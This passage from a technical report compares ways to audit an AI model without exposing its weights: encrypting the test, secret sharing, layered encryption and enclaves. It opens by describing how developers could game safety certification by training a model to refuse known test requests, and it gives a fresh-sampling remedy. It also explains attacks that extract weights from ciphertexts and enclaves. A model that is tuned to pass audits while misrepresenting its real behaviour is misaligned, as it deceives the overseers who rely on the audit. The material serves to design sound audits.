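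Luck and colleagues examined nine published methods for certifying models. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset. The main experiments used decision trees on tables of data about people, and the tests on neural networks were only preliminary. The results therefore do not show how easily a developer could do this with a large language model, though training one to refuse 1,000 known requests does not sound difficult.

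Their remedy is for the auditor to draw a fresh test only after the developer has committed to the model, as zkLLMPoT already requires. By their formula, a model with a true failure rate above 8% would fail 3% or fewer of 1,000 randomly drawn requests with a probability of at most 2e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 1.3%. With 10,000 requests, the probability of such a result is below 0.1% for any model with a true failure rate above 5%.

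Timestamps can record this order for later readers. The archive needs one timestamp on C from before the auditor revealed the test, and another on the test and the proof. The auditor can also publish a salted hash of the test before receiving C, which shows that the auditor did not choose the questions to suit the model. But no timestamp can show whether someone at the auditor's office had already sent the developer a copy of the test.

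## How can an audit avoid leaving encrypted weights for a later attacker?

An audit leaves no encrypted weights with outsiders if the developer keeps the weights and the auditor encrypts the test instead. Other designs split the weights into random-looking shares, or run the test inside a chip that keeps its memory encrypted. Each of these still leaves something an outsider could record, and how that recording is protected depends on the design.

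Renewal keeps old proofs convincing but does not protect secrecy, because the developer cannot re-encrypt copies that other people hold. *Long Term Confidentiality* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2012) points out that encryption based on a hardness assumption cannot guarantee long-term secrecy. Unconditionally secure ciphers can, but agreeing on and managing their keys is impractical.

### Encrypting the test instead of the weights

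The second variant of the running example can be turned round.

1. The auditor generates the keys, keeps the secret key and encrypts the 1,000 requests.
2. The developer runs the model on the encrypted requests, using its ordinary, readable weights.
3. The developer returns the encrypted answers, and the auditor decrypts and scores them.

The four systems that ran language models under encryption already work this way, and the fastest took 21.6 seconds to produce its first token. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls such encryption impractical by several orders of magnitude for models of this type. That is fair for everyday use, but an auditor who runs one test before a release may be able to wait a week or two.

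*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) reduces the work for simpler checks on AI agents. A server computes only dot products or linear scores on encrypted data. The controller holds the key, decrypts the results, and compares them with a threshold.

Homomorphic encryption does not show which model the developer ran, so a developer could answer with a safer model than the one behind the commitment C. The auditor can catch this by revealing some of the requests afterwards and demanding zero-knowledge proofs of the committed model's answers to them. If the committed model would have complied with 100 of the 1,000 requests and the substitute refused them all, revealing 50 at random would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of missing the fraud. At zkLLM's speed of about 15 minutes per proof, 50 proofs would take half a day. The homomorphic computation and the proof round numbers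 differently, so the auditor should compare refusals, not exact wording.

### What the returned ciphertexts reveal

The auditor never receives the weights, but the encrypted answers can leak them. Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, warn that returned ciphertexts "may completely leak" the computation that produced them. A scheme that prevents this has circuit privacy.

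Suppose the developer's whole model is 3x + 5y, where 3 and 5 are the secret weights, and all arithmetic is modulo 10,007. The auditor encrypts x = 1 and y = 1 at a scale of 1,000, with errors of 1 and −1. The auditor then decrypts the answer, gets 3 × 1,001 + 5 × 999 = 7,998, and rounds it to 8,000. This should reveal only that the weights add up to 8.

But the auditor also knows the random polynomials in the two inputs, say 23 + 58X and 71 + 14X. The developer's computation combines them in the same way as the messages, so the answer contains 3(23 + 58X) + 5(71 + 14X) = 424 + 244X. That gives two equations for the two weights:

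23w₁ + 71w₂ = 424 and 58w₁ + 14w₂ = 244.

Their solution is 3 and 5. A real ciphertext would supply 65,536 equations like these.

The developer can hide this part by adding a fresh encryption of zero to the answer, but the error still leaks. The auditor chose the errors 1 and −1, so the total error of −2 equals w₁ − w₂. Together with the sum of 8, this again gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 5.

Noise flooding hides the error under much larger random noise. In the toy example, the developer could add a random number between −400 and 400, and the auditor would still round the result to 8,000. A shift of 2 is hard to notice under that noise, but it changes the distribution by about one part in 400, which is far too much for cryptography. Kluczniak and Santato calculate that to reach 128 bits of security, the developer must add about 85 bits of noise for the simplest computation they consider, and about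 128 bits of noise for one with three levels of multiplication and a width of 256. They also prove that much less noise would let an efficient attacker distinguish between two computations.

Either amount would swamp an answer at the 58-bit scale of the CKKS example set. The developer would have to run the whole computation at higher precision, which uses up the modulus faster and requires more bootstrapping. The published timings for language models do not appear to include this extra work. For Gazelle, an older system for small image classifiers, *XONN* (2019) estimates that flooding would make the homomorphic part 3 to 3.6 times slower. *Sanitization of FHE ciphertexts* (Ducas and Stehlé, 2016) describes a less demanding method based on repeated bootstrapping, but it was designed for exact schemes, not CKKS.

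Flooding does not make the answers safe forever. Kluczniak and Santato's proof assumes that the random part of the answer is perfectly random once the developer has added an encryption of zero. In their version of CKKS, the random choices behind that encryption supply only about five bits of randomness per coefficient, but a coefficient with a 60-bit modulus needs 60 bits to be perfectly random. The rest of the apparent randomness depends on Ring-LWE being hard to solve. An auditor who stored the answers and later broke Ring-LWE could at least test guesses about the weights.

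A stored answer still gives an attacker much less to work with than an encrypted model. With a 60-bit modulus, each answer ciphertext is about 1 MB. A thousand answers of 20 tokens each take 20,000 ciphertexts, which could in principle hold all 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model. If only the errors leaked, at ten bits per coefficient, the same answers could hold at most about 12% of it. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) uses a similar argument to justify leaving out flooding. It also warns that the proof that flooding works assumes honestly generated keys and freshly encrypted inputs, and that common libraries such as Microsoft SEAL provide no circuit privacy.

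Hybrid schemes, a popular shortcut, leak far more. The server computes only the linear layers under encryption, and the client decrypts each layer's output, applies the nonlinear step and encrypts the result again. Some designs shuffle the outputs to hide the weights. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an attack that defeats this. The client sends an input of all zeros, then inputs with a single 1 in each position. The first reply contains the layer's constant offsets, and each later reply contains one column of the weight matrix plus those offsets. Rounding removes the noise, and shuffling hides the order of the numbers but not their values. In a small image classifier with 270,000 parameters, 5,712 queries recovered these values exactly for all 21 linear layers. The attack needs neither a quantum computer nor any progress in breaking lattice-based encryption.

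### The auditor's tests become the long-term secret

In the reversed design, the developer can store the encrypted requests and wait for a break in Ring-LWE. This risk is smaller because the auditor can stop using a test. If the developer decrypts the 2026 requests in 2035, it gains little unless the auditor is still using them. Two or three years of secrecy may be enough for ordinary questions, although requests with expert detail about weapons could stay sensitive for much longer.

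The auditor must also not give the developer raw decrypted answers. The developer could use them in the attack that Li and Micciancio described to compute the auditor's secret key and read every request. The developer's own flooding noise does not prevent this, because the developer already has the ciphertext that contains it. The auditor should release only a rounded score, or add its own noise, sized for the worst case.

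### Splitting the weights into shares

Secret sharing can protect the weights without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve. To share a weight of 37 between three organisations, the developer picks a random slope, say 20, and computes points on the line 37 + 20x modulo 101. The organisations receive 57, 77 and 97, the values at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two can work out the line and recover 37. A single organisation learns nothing about the weight, because each possible weight fits exactly one line through its point. *POTSHARDS*, an archive built on this idea, stores data without encryption keys.

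The organisations can also renew their shares in a way that does protect secrecy. They add a new random line through zero, such as 11x, which changes the shares to 68, 99 and 29, and then delete the old ones. A thief who stole the first share before the change and the second after it would have 57 and 99, which give a weight of 15 instead of 37. If two organisations delete their shares after the audit, the third can never recover the weights, however powerful its computers become. This fails if two organisations secretly keep their shares and later combine them.

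Secret sharing a model for an audit takes a manageable amount of storage, although Smith, Tabassum and colleagues describe the method as impractical at scale for archives. Each share of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 56 GB at 64 bits per weight, compared with 5.3 TB for the same model under homomorphic encryption.

Computing on the shares is harder. The simplest scheme, which *MPCache* (2025) describes, splits a number x into two random parts with x = x₀ + x₁. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating. Multiplication produces

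(x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁,

and the two middle terms combine numbers that different parties hold.

Oblivious transfer can compute those terms. One party offers two values and the other takes one. The first does not learn which one the other took, and the second does not learn the remaining value. Suppose the first party holds 37 and the second holds a secret bit, 1. The first picks a random number, 60, and offers 60 for a bit of 0 or 97 for a bit of 1. The second takes 97 and the first keeps −60, so their shares add up to 37 × 1.

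Oblivious transfer again relies on a hardness assumption, because two parties who only exchange digital messages cannot both be protected unconditionally. Much the same reasoning shows that no commitment is both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. If the second party stores the messages and later breaks the cryptography, it can read the value it did not take, subtract, and obtain 37. If the oblivious transfer is based on elliptic curves, a large quantum computer could decrypt the stored messages.

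Three or more parties can multiply secret-shared values without oblivious transfer or any hardness assumption if a majority are honest and their connections are private. But private connections normally depend on encryption too, so an eavesdropper who records every link and later decrypts the traffic can reassemble the weights. *ArchiveSafe LT* calls private channels for secret sharing costly and complex to set up. For the initial delivery, an easy solution is to carry the shares by hand on ordinary drives.

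The traffic during the computation is too large for that. *Comet* (2025) reports that models with about 7 billion parameters take more than 60 minutes to produce 16 tokens over a connection of 5 gigabits per second. Communication takes up over 90% of that time, which is long enough to send about 2 TB. At that speed, the 1,000 requests would take about six weeks. The parties can encrypt the traffic with AES-256, using keys they exchanged in person, so that an eavesdropper would have to break AES to read it.

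The result is also hard to archive. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that the parties have to interact while the computation runs, whereas an auditor can check a stored proof months later. *MPCache* assumes that every party follows the protocol, so its method would not catch one that falsified the score.

### Adding layers around homomorphic ciphertexts

Some audits may still need to give a third party encrypted weights, for example if the developer cannot be trusted to run the test. The developer can then make the ciphertexts harder to steal and break.

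The simplest precaution is to limit copies of the encrypted weights. The third party could compute on a machine in a guarded room and erase the disks afterwards. Limiting outgoing traffic helps less than it seems, because an intruder could shrink the ciphertexts before copying them. At 10 megabits per second, copying the full 5.3 TB would take 49 days, but reducing the modulus to about 30 bits would shrink the ciphertexts to about 100 GB, which could be copied in a day.

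Larger parameters help against gradual progress on Ring-LWE, but unstructured lattices are too slow for running a language model.

An audit can add a second layer of ordinary encryption to transfers and stored disks. AES-256 is a good choice because the best general quantum attack on it takes about 2^128 steps. The key exchange is usually the weak point, so a hybrid of two key-exchange schemes is safer.

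The usual hybrid combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. It protects against a flaw in ML-KEM that ordinary computers could exploit, but a large quantum computer would break the elliptic curve and leave only ML-KEM. For weights, a better pair is ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, which relies on unstructured lattices. Official advice on hybrids conflicts. CIRG encourages them, while *Q-Day survival guide* (Savage, 2026) lists combinations of quantum-resistant and classical schemes among the things CNSA 2.0 does not allow. The developer could avoid needing a hybrid by handing over a 32-byte AES key in person.

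The party that computes on the weights must remove these outer layers first, so they protect only against other people:

| Attacker | What the attacker must break |
|---|---|
| Someone who records the transfer | The key exchange or AES-256, then Ring-LWE |
| Someone who steals the disks but not their key | AES-256, then Ring-LWE |
| Someone who hacks the machine during the audit | Ring-LWE |
| The third party itself | Ring-LWE |

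### Trusted hardware

An enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its own memory, so even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. This signature, called an attestation, lets the developer and the auditor check the program before they send it the weights and the test.

Enclaves are much faster than the other designs. Trask and colleagues ran a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private test questions inside an Nvidia H100 enclave, and they reported a computing overhead of less than 5%. They could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Because the enclave ran in Google's cloud, the weights stayed on Google's infrastructure, and the evaluators had to send their private questions there.

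If someone other than the developer owns the enclave, the developer has to send the weights to it, and an attacker can record the encrypted transfer. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave creates a fresh key pair and the developer sends it the encrypted model. Destroying the enclave's key after the audit does not help if a quantum computer can recover that key from the recorded key exchange. The transfer needs the same protection against quantum attack as any other, and software can provide it.

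The connection inside the computer is harder to fix. The processor and the graphics chip agree on a key by Diffie–Hellman, then pass encrypted data through shared memory that the host computer can read (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). Shor's algorithm breaks Diffie–Hellman, so a cloud company that recorded the key exchange and the data could decrypt the weights years later, even though the enclave was supposed to protect them from that company.

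Someone who recovers an attestation key can impersonate a genuine enclave and receive the next set of weights, but cannot decrypt weights that went to a real one. AMD and Intel use elliptic-curve signatures for attestation, according to Savage, and Nertney describes a 384-bit elliptic-curve key burned into each H100. Once those signatures can be broken, old attestations also lose their value as evidence unless a timestamp shows that they predate the break.

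*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) classifies these signatures as "hardware-locked" because only the chip's manufacturer can change the algorithm. Savage concludes that owners must replace all current hardware of this kind within two to four years. As of June 2026, Intel had promised quantum-resistant products by 2029, while AMD and Nvidia had published no timetable for their attestation keys.

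Attackers have also defeated attestation without a quantum computer:

- *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the seed of the attestation keys from one generation of AMD chips, which is enough to forge reports.
- In October 2025, an attack called TEE.Fail extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems with a $1,000 device attached to the memory connection, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.
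- Researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

A thief who uses one of these methods can read the weights immediately. Enclaves therefore leave less ciphertext for an attacker to collect, but they add a risk that the weights will be stolen during the audit.

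| Design | What an outsider could record | What protects the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party holds homomorphically encrypted weights | The whole encrypted model | Ring-LWE | Slower than encrypting the test |
| The same, with outer layers | The whole encrypted model, in a second layer of encryption | Ring-LWE and the outer layers against outsiders, Ring-LWE alone against the third party | Little extra |
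| Auditor encrypts the test | Encrypted answers | Noise flooding and Ring-LWE | 21.6 seconds to the first token for 8 billion parameters, before flooding |
| Two-party secret sharing | One share and the messages exchanged | Oblivious transfer and network encryption | Over 60 minutes for 16 tokens at about 7 billion parameters |
| Secret sharing with an honest majority | Single shares and encrypted traffic | No assumption against a single party, network encryption against eavesdroppers | Depends mainly on the network |
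| Enclave | Key exchanges and encrypted traffic | The key exchanges, and trust in the chip and its manufacturer | Under 5% extra computing time |
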